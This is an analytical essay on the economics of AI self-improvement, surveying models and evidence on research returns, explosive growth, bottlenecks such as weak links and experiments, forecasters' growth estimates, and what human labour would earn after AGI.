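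Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to describe how many new infections each case causes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies the idea to AI research. If the number is 1.5, an improvement can grow by at most 50% with each development cycle. Adding compute or staff makes progress faster but doesn't change the number. The number can fall back below 1 as research gets harder, which would make the self-amplifying period temporary.

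Burtsev adds that an industry can be above 1 even when no single company is. Suppose an improvement at either of two labs leads to 0.7 further improvements at the same lab and 0.4 at its rival, which hires its staff and reads its papers. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total, so the two labs together could sustain an explosion that neither could sustain alone.

### Estimates of the returns to research

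Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for the three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects other published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and a range of 1 to 4 from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson.

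Chan and colleagues calculate the tenfold speed-up from Ho and Whitfill's figures, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three subfields. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency (A) multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate increases tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Software efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months, so this would take about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

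A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The value of λ affects the timing, which depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. Halving both would leave *r* unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

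The data could also make estimates of *r* too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly over the period the estimates cover, so some gains credited to software may have depended on bigger computers. That would make *r* too high for a world with fixed compute. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make *r* too low. Ho and Whitfill had to count researchers by the names on published papers. Economists have tested these equations on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, far more slowly than the progress at issue here.

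### Is progress already accelerating?

AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026, but that share doesn't measure how much faster the company makes progress. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but code is only one part of research. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

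*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if compute and staff stopped growing. The test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many AI benchmarks into a single score. By the paper's rough calculation, the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

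Anthropic's public models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers estimated that their own productivity rose fourfold, or about 9% per point. Passing the test would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect each point to raise productivity more as models improve. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the value of AI in research is rising fast.

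METR has also investigated Anthropic from the inside. According to the commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research. It reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The doubling is compatible with the negative result of Cunningham and colleagues, because AI could make research twice as fast without the extra progress being enough to produce the next speed-up.

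The most dramatic curve comes from OpenAI. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Current models are below 0.8. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

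AI research by AI is probably not the main reason. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and automation only in part, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of human research at once.

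The slow early stretch is also misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models improved greatly, because OpenAI was making its gains in later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Loss does not measure these gains. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it also misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

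AI progress has sped up, partly because AI is doing some of the AI research. But no curve of this kind can show whether the process can sustain itself. Burtsev's model allows very fast progress with a reproduction number below 1, and Ord shows that a rising growth rate over a few months is compatible with several futures.

### What could slow the loop

AIs that do research need compute for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient software wouldn't solve this, because each experiment would need less compute, but the largest runs would also become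 effectively bigger, so the experiments would have to grow too.

But experiments may not need to grow in this way. Researchers can already predict some features of a large model from very small ones, and AI might get better at such predictions. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. A related worry is that many past improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help mainly in large training runs. If compute stayed fixed, such improvements would stop helping. But perhaps researchers found so many of them only because compute was growing, which gave them little reason to look for other kinds.

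Training a leading model can take three months or more, which looks like the floor in the Solomonoff example. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving a model after its main training instead of starting again, and by training more efficiently so that a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. Nobody knows how much time these methods can save. Even with a three-month floor, growth could be very fast if each training run brought a large enough improvement.

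The number of researchers who can usefully work at once also limits progress. With λ at 0.6, the standard model implies that a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a year's work would take about two hours. Trammell (2026) objects to this kind of extrapolation in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell argues that no number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to try changes, see what happened and try again. AI experiments also contain steps that must wait for earlier ones.

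Trammell's model therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that allow many researchers to work side by side. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it improves more slowly than AI software, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise forever.

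AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off gain, but still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion. But copies share blind spots, so a hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

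### Capability and efficiency

Some research tasks may take years to automate, but the standard model doesn't account for them. It assumes that enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve, and its speed depends on the slower one. If efficiency soars but AI still can't do a tenth of the tasks, the people doing that tenth soon limit the pace of all the research. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the same chips are spread over more tasks and the supply of automated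 research doesn't grow.

In this model, an explosion doesn't require full automation. The share of tasks that only people can do may never reach zero, as long as it keeps shrinking fast enough. To estimate how fast it is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that remains for people. Only part of this progress counts, because the rest came from more compute.

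Both kinds of progress then have a return that works like *r*, with 1 as the threshold. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the chosen input ranges. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so an explosion could fail to occur even where both returns exceed 1. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fastest fifth. Better data on the rate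 of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than data on all the other inputs combined.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate efficiency from capability, but in their model efficiency raises capability, capability raises research output, and research raises efficiency. The strengths of these links multiply, so a strong link can make up for a weak one, whereas in Tadepalli's model the weaker return determines the outcome.

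They also answer different questions. The 9% calculation concerns the strength of the loop in recent years, while Tadepalli asks where it leads in the long run, so a loop too weak today could still pass Tadepalli's test. They nearly agree on the ratio of efficiency growth to research effort growth, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 1 and Tadepalli at 1.07. Both figures are uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold.

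Uneven automation could also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, half of it for a process that AI is good at improving and half for one that it isn't. Even if AI made its half free, the run would still cost $50 million, so efficiency would only double. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it advances quickly enough in both software and hardware, but nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

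The availability of data may determine how widely an intelligence explosion spreads. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for machines that surpass them. Developers have partly replaced such text by having models attempt problems and learn from the successful attempts. This works well in mathematics, coding and much of AI research, where a computer can check the answer quickly. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

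AI could therefore get better at improving AI much faster than it gets better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and it would not necessarily speed up growth in the wider economy. But it might not stay narrow, because a system that was good only at improving software could discover how to learn a new skill from a few examples, then apply that method to the jobs it had been bad at.

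## Would an intelligence explosion make the whole economy explode?

An AI system might design a better battery factory in an afternoon, but its owners would still have to buy land, get planning permission, wait for a grid connection, pour concrete and find a supply of lithium. Better AI could shorten some of these steps a lot and others hardly at all, so AI that is a thousand times as capable might not even double the number of batteries the economy produces.

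Economists usually measure an economy's output by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. An economy growing by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and one growing by 30% doubles in less than three. People use "explosive growth" loosely for rates of 30% or so, far above anything in a rich country's history. Growth theorists also use the term in a strict sense, for a growth rate that keeps rising until output in the model reaches infinity on a finite date, called a singularity. An economy that doubled every year would be explosive only in the loose sense. Restrepo's model is also of this milder kind, because its growth follows the growth of compute without a singularity.

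### Research that pays for more research

Chip designers use software, software engineers use chips, and the sales of both pay for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build these links into a model of the whole economy. It contains two feedback loops:

- In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software supplies more AI researchers to design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers to improve software.
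- In the economic loop, higher output leaves more money for chips, laboratories and research, which raise output again.

Diminishing returns work against both loops, because ideas get harder to find and extra machines add less when the number of people stays the same. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome this. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson and colleagues write that for this to happen, each dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

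As a simplified example of how the loops add up, suppose an economy doubles its machines and its research spending, but not its population. If output then more than doubles, the economy can afford the next doubling sooner than the last, and growth explodes. With capital's share of income at one third, doubling the machines alone raises output by about 26%. If AI takes over 20% of the work that people do, doubling the machines raises output by about 38%, because production relies more on them. Growth then explodes if the extra research ultimately raises productivity by more than about 45%.

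Because the loops reinforce each other, software research doesn't have to sustain an explosion alone. The economy could explode even if *r*, the returns to research effort in software, were somewhat below 1.

Using published estimates of how fast research returns diminish, Davidson and colleagues find that automating 13% of the tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards an explosion as automating a task in producing ordinary goods, because research returns have historically diminished much more slowly in chips than elsewhere.

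The most striking simulation combines fully automated software research with 5% automation in the rest of the economy, and it reaches a singularity within six years. Those six years don't include the time needed to fully automate software research. The simulation also assumes that recent trends in AI continue, where the world's stock of compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that chip research keeps paying off as well as it has in the past. An economy only just past the threshold for explosive growth could still take many decades to approach the singularity.

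The most important assumption is the formula for combining the work of people and machines. Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas function, under which doubling one input always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce the other inputs are. Under this formula, if AI does 5% of the work, a million times as much AI work doubles the economy's output, and another million-fold increase doubles it again, with no limit. In a real economy, the other 95% of the work would probably become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues accept this, and describe the six-year figure as a back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks.

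### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that every task is essential. Output then depends mostly on the weakest tasks, as a chain's strength depends on its weakest link.

Suppose a bakery's output depends on two equally important tasks, baking and delivery, and equals their harmonic mean:

output = 2 / (1/baking + 1/delivery)

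If both tasks are at 1, output is 1. Now let AI improve the baking while delivery stays at 1:

| Baking | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| Infinite | 2 |

Infinitely productive baking only doubles output, the same gain as making both tasks twice as productive. The table assumes the bakers stop working once the machines take over. If they instead joined the drivers and doubled deliveries, output would reach 4, which is still finite.

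Jones and Tonetti's general formula for the gain is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Here *s* is the share of the economy's costs that goes on the tasks AI makes infinitely productive, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, meaning how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The bakery has *s* at one half and σ at one half. For the whole economy, the formula multiplies output by these amounts:

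| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, a third of the economy | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, free and unlimited cognitive work would make the economy less than a fifth bigger. But the gain is extremely sensitive to σ and becomes infinite at 1. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, which is for capital and labour as a whole, not individual tasks. Past data also come from economies in which people did most of the thinking, so they may be a poor guide to one in which machines do.

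Jones and Tonetti also apply the model to the past. They calculate that since 1950, machines have improved at the tasks they perform at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Most of the benefit of automating a task therefore comes after the switch, as the machine keeps improving faster than people do. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of their later productivity growth would not have happened. The weak point is the estimate of how many tasks firms automated each year, which comes from asking ChatGPT. If the true rate were half that estimate, the lower bound on the gap would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

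They then project the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In a faster scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite by about 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. This scenario already looks too fast, because it starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate in 2025.

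### Can automation outrun the weak links?

The weak-links argument holds as long as some links stay weak. Suppose output is the harmonic mean of ten equally important tasks, and AI makes them infinitely productive one at a time. Automating the first raises output by only 11%. Automating the fifth brings output to twice its original level, automating the ninth raises it from five times that level to ten times, and automating the tenth removes the limit. Most of the gain comes at the end, so years of disappointing growth could come before a very sudden acceleration.

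Davidson and colleagues also reply that, in their own model, bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth would accelerate once AI had automated the vast majority of weak links, but expects the need to automate so many to delay the large gains. In Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links might also bring the dangers sooner, because an attacker has to break only one, such as the financial system.

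The main disagreement is therefore over how quickly the list of human tasks will shrink. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones does and, mainly for that reason, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 (*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, 2026). Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

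Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario may be too slow for AI in one respect. It assumes that machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, while the efficiency of AI software currently doubles about every 4.5 months. But that pace applies to the software, not to everything people might use it for. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If people kept doing even 3% of tasks forever, growth in the model would eventually fall to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks. The economy would be much richer by then, but it would not have exploded in the strict sense.

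### From better technology to more factories

Wiring and nursing are physical work, so getting around the weak links requires robots. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to lead to a technology explosion, with a century of progress in a decade, and then to an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines.

They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their cautious scenario, AI's research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches that of all human researchers, far more than the 10,000-fold requirement. But the allowance for experiments is a guess. If thinking and experimenting are weak links, like baking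 and delivery, no amount of extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress in mathematics or computer science can continue while medicine waits for clinical trials. This is a good argument about the number of discoveries, which add up across fields, but a weaker one about GDP, because a theorem doesn't replace a missing medicine. They also expect AI to put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most informative experiments, to replace some experiments with simulations, and eventually to have robots run the rest.

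Factories have so far needed people to run them, so a country that kept adding machines soon ran short of workers. Capable robots would end that shortage. They could mine the ore, make the parts and assemble more robots, so the industrial base could double repeatedly. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) single out self-replicating machines as a case with dramatic consequences across a range of growth models.

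MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could double every few years or even every few months, judging by how long factories and robots take to build. They don't rule out much faster rates, because some living things double in days. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how long the economy's machinery would take to reproduce itself if labour were free. It gets a doubling time of about a year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* gives the same figure even under heavy regulation. Both estimates assume full automation, so they don't indicate how soon an economy could get rid of its human weak links.

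Today's robots are a long way from this. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse judged that robots in general-purpose settings were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. Robot production doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, a kind of gearbox, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is around 30 times present output but tiny compared with a workforce of billions.

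Physical limits leave a lot of room for growth. People now produce energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much. Solar farms in space could in principle collect over a billion times more again. MacAskill and Moorhouse also don't expect a shortage of iron, copper or silicon to stop growth early.

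Waste heat sets a nearer limit on Earth. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on the planet, temperatures would rise by tens of degrees, regardless of greenhouse gases. That much power is about 5,000 times present energy production. Energy use would reach that level in nearly three centuries if it grew by 3% a year, or in about 12 years if it doubled every year. GDP could still grow by using energy more efficiently or by producing things that need little of it, but factories could not keep doubling on Earth for long.

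### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Both estimates are for the gradual adoption of fairly limited AI, not for superintelligence. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that AI able to automate all work could bring growth of 30% a year or more.

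Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public about US growth. Each gave an overall forecast and a forecast for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do them. The median forecasts for annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years to each date, were:

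| | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% probability. Even if it happened, their median forecast was one extra percentage point of annual growth. Over 25 years, that would make the economy about 27% larger than it would otherwise be, whereas growth of 30% a year would make it about 700 times its present size. Individual forecasts varied widely, and some AI experts forecast annual growth well above 10%.

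Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. This fits the dispute over weak links, in which both sides can assume the same machines and still predict very different growth rates. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than the full group invited, though weighting the answers for experience and region made little difference.

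AI has advanced a great deal since the survey ended in February 2026. In July more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including more than a dozen Nobel laureates, called for urgent work on the economics of transformative AI. Davidson and colleagues were among the first to sign.

### Growth so far

The US economy is growing faster than it did in 2025, but not explosively. GDP grew by 2.1% in 2025, according to the Russian financial news report *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (MFD.RU, 2026). In 2026, it grew at an annual rate of 2.5% in the first quarter and 2.2% in the second (Financial Express, *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*, 2026), then 4.3% in the third (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026). These rates average about 3%, above the 2.3% that the Federal Reserve projected in September for the whole year.

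The 4.3% is higher than economists' forecast for the rapid scenario, but it is weak evidence of an explosion. It covers only three months, and the first official estimate was 3.4%. Much of the upward revision to investment came from revised software prices, and another official estimate is due on 23 December. In dpa-AFX's *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics attributes the strong quarter partly to a "rampant AI boom" and expects growth next year to depend increasingly on investment. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. GDP growth also differs from productivity growth, because output rises when people work more hours or firms buy more machines.

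Past forecasts were much less accurate about AI itself than about the economy. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July.

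Yet most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Their record is therefore a reason to distrust slow forecasts of AI's abilities, but not yet the weak-links argument. Ordinary growth today is also weak evidence against a later explosion, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, an economy that eventually explodes looks the same for the next 75 years as one that never does.

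The share of work that AI does might give an earlier warning. Todd reports that AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most forecasters had expected. The 13% threshold of Davidson and colleagues counts only tasks that AI has taken over from people, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

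## What would human work be worth?

When AI takes over a task, the people who did it need something else to sell. Ishizaki and Sugiyama argue that superintelligence would leave them with nothing an employer would have a practical reason to buy.

### Instrumental and intrinsic value

Employers mostly pay for work because of what it achieves, which Ishizaki and Sugiyama call its instrumental value. Intrinsic value is whatever value a thing has apart from its usefulness. Their argument that only intrinsic value would survive runs like this:

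1. Whatever goal an employer has, a superintelligence can achieve it better than a person can.
2. Employers therefore replace people in practically every task, as long as the AI costs no more.
3. An employer might still keep somebody on out of sympathy. But a superintelligence could make an exact copy of that person, or a copy who seems even more pitiable, and the copy would attract at least as much sympathy.
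4. Machines can therefore also supply any value that depends on how somebody feels.
5. What remains is a value that depends on nobody's judgement. Everything has it equally, from a Mercedes-Benz to a grain of sand, and Ishizaki and Sugiyama identify it with art.

The example of the copied person is weaker than it looks. A shopkeeper who keeps an ageing bookkeeper on after thirty years is loyal to the person who worked there all that time, and a copy made yesterday did not. Ishizaki and Sugiyama themselves acknowledge that people may value an original and its copy differently. An exact copy would presumably also be a person who needs to earn a living, so the example shows people facing more competition from other people while paid human work continues.

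For the last step, Ishizaki and Sugiyama rely on two theorems. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, all methods of searching for the best option perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose each of two boxes may or may not hold a prize, which gives four possible arrangements. Whichever box a person opens first, it holds a prize in two of the four. The two choices tie because all four arrangements count equally. If prizes are usually in the left box, it is better to start there.

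According to Satosi Watanabe's Ugly Duckling theorem, a duckling has as much in common with each of two swans as the swans have with each other, unless some properties count for more than others. Each possible group of the three birds defines a property that its members share, and any two birds belong together in exactly two groups, the pair itself and the group of all three.

Neither theorem is about worth. Ishizaki and Sugiyama infer that everything has the same value without an observer, but that doesn't follow, just as two parcels don't weigh the same merely because nobody has weighed them. Labour markets also have many observers, because customers judge the work they buy. If equal average performance meant equal worth, a superintelligence would be worth no more than a program that guesses at random.

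Even if the conclusion were true, it wouldn't help anyone earn a living. Buyers pay for one thing instead of another because they prefer it, so a value that everything has equally can't support a wage. Only the second step of the argument matters for wages, and it depends on what the machines cost.

### Wages when compute can do everything

Restrepo's model starts from these costs because AGI in the model means that compute can do every type of work at a finite cost. Output depends on how much of each type gets done, with constant returns to scale, so doubling every type of work doubles output.

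Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing without bottleneck work. More exactly, if output grows without limit, then either the amount of bottleneck work or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, growing food, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is everything else, and the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed. Restrepo suggests it might include hospitality, design, the arts, customer support and the work of judges and academic economists.

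In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Suppose AI drives every lorry but only people repair roads. As the number of lorries grows, road capacity becomes the bottleneck, and each extra mile of good road becomes more valuable. Repairing a mile takes a large but finite amount of compute, so the repair eventually becomes worth more than the compute, and machines start doing it. Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, allows for weak links, which are essential tasks that machines never learn.

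People can keep doing supplementary work, but their pay is limited by the value of the compute needed to replace them. If replacing a waiter takes compute that would earn $30 an hour elsewhere, a restaurant will keep a waiter who costs $25 an hour but switch to a machine if the wage rises above $30. Waiters keep their jobs in this model because there are enough of them to hold their wages below the cost of a machine.

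Before AGI, people and computers do different things, and each makes the other more productive. Afterwards, a worker is in effect a bit of extra compute. A plumber whose daily work would take 50 units of compute frees those 50 units for something else. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes a simple sum:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Y is output, Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all the workers, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. Each worker earns A times the compute needed to replace that worker. If some work is supplementary, the people who do it add less than this to output and earn less.

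Suppose there are 100 workers, each equal to one unit of compute, and A is 1:

| Units of compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

Nobody's wage has fallen, but almost all the income now goes to whoever owns the compute. Everyone else also depends much less on the workers. If half of them stopped working, output would fall by 25% in the first row and by 0.5% in the last. Restrepo's title, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to this smaller loss, which matters for people's bargaining power as well as their pay.

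By Restrepo's brain-based estimates, all the world's computers could replace at most about 100,000 people, so the economy is still far from the first row. If compute keeps doubling every seven months, as it has recently, it would match the whole population in roughly ten to thirteen years. Restrepo also cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 operations a second, at which labour's share would be less than one part in 10^25.

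Wages can rise in a second version of the model, in which AI also does scientific research and new knowledge makes each worker and each chip more productive. If compute grew by 30% a year and knowledge raised productivity by 15% a year, output would grow by about 45% and wages by 15%. Workers would keep getting richer even as labour's share of income fell towards zero.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't save the labour share

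Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Even if one country is better than another at making everything, both gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. The essay *what will remain for people to do* applies this to AGI and concludes that it would be efficient to leave some tasks to people even if machines were better at all of them.

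Restrepo's model is consistent with this. Suppose AI needs 2 units of compute to do what a person does in an hour of translation, and 50 units to do what the same person does in an hour of cooking. That person should cook, because it frees 25 times as much compute. Comparative advantage determines which job people do, and they can always save compute in some job. But they earn the value of 50 units for an hour of cooking, however much compute the economy has.

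If cooking is bottleneck work, the economy gains by having machines cook as well as translate. If people specialised in cooking and machines did all the translation, the number of cooks would fix the amount of cooking while translation grew without limit. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's own example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. When one country is much larger, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. Here, the stock of compute is the large country.

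Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Philip Trammell, uses Italians to make the same point. They earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, because they can trade with everyone else, but everyone else collects far more of the world's income.

### When wages could fall

Restrepo argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as people did before, and earn the old wages there. Individual workers could still earn less, because the argument applies only to total wages. The baseline is an economy in which compute automates no work.

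A small example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose output is the square root of the amount of translation times the amount of plumbing. There is one translator and one plumber, and neither can learn the other's trade. There are 10,000 units of compute, and at first a unit does as much as a person in any trade that AI has learned:

| | Output | Translator's wage | Plumber's wage |
|---|---|---|---|
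| AI can do neither job | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI can only translate | 100 | 0.005 | 50 |
| AI can do both | 5,001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Translation then needs 100 times less compute | 50,005 | 0.05 | 5 |

Total wages never fall below 1, as Restrepo's argument requires. But between the second row and the third, the plumber loses 99% of a very high wage while output grows fiftyfold. Plumbing was valuable because it was the only work machines couldn't do, and it loses that advantage once they can.

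In *Discussion* (2025), a comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian object to Restrepo's optimism about workers on similar grounds. Today's economy is already partly automated, so the relevant change is from partial to full automation, and they see no guarantee that workers would gain from it. They cite research by Thompson and David Autor, which found that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

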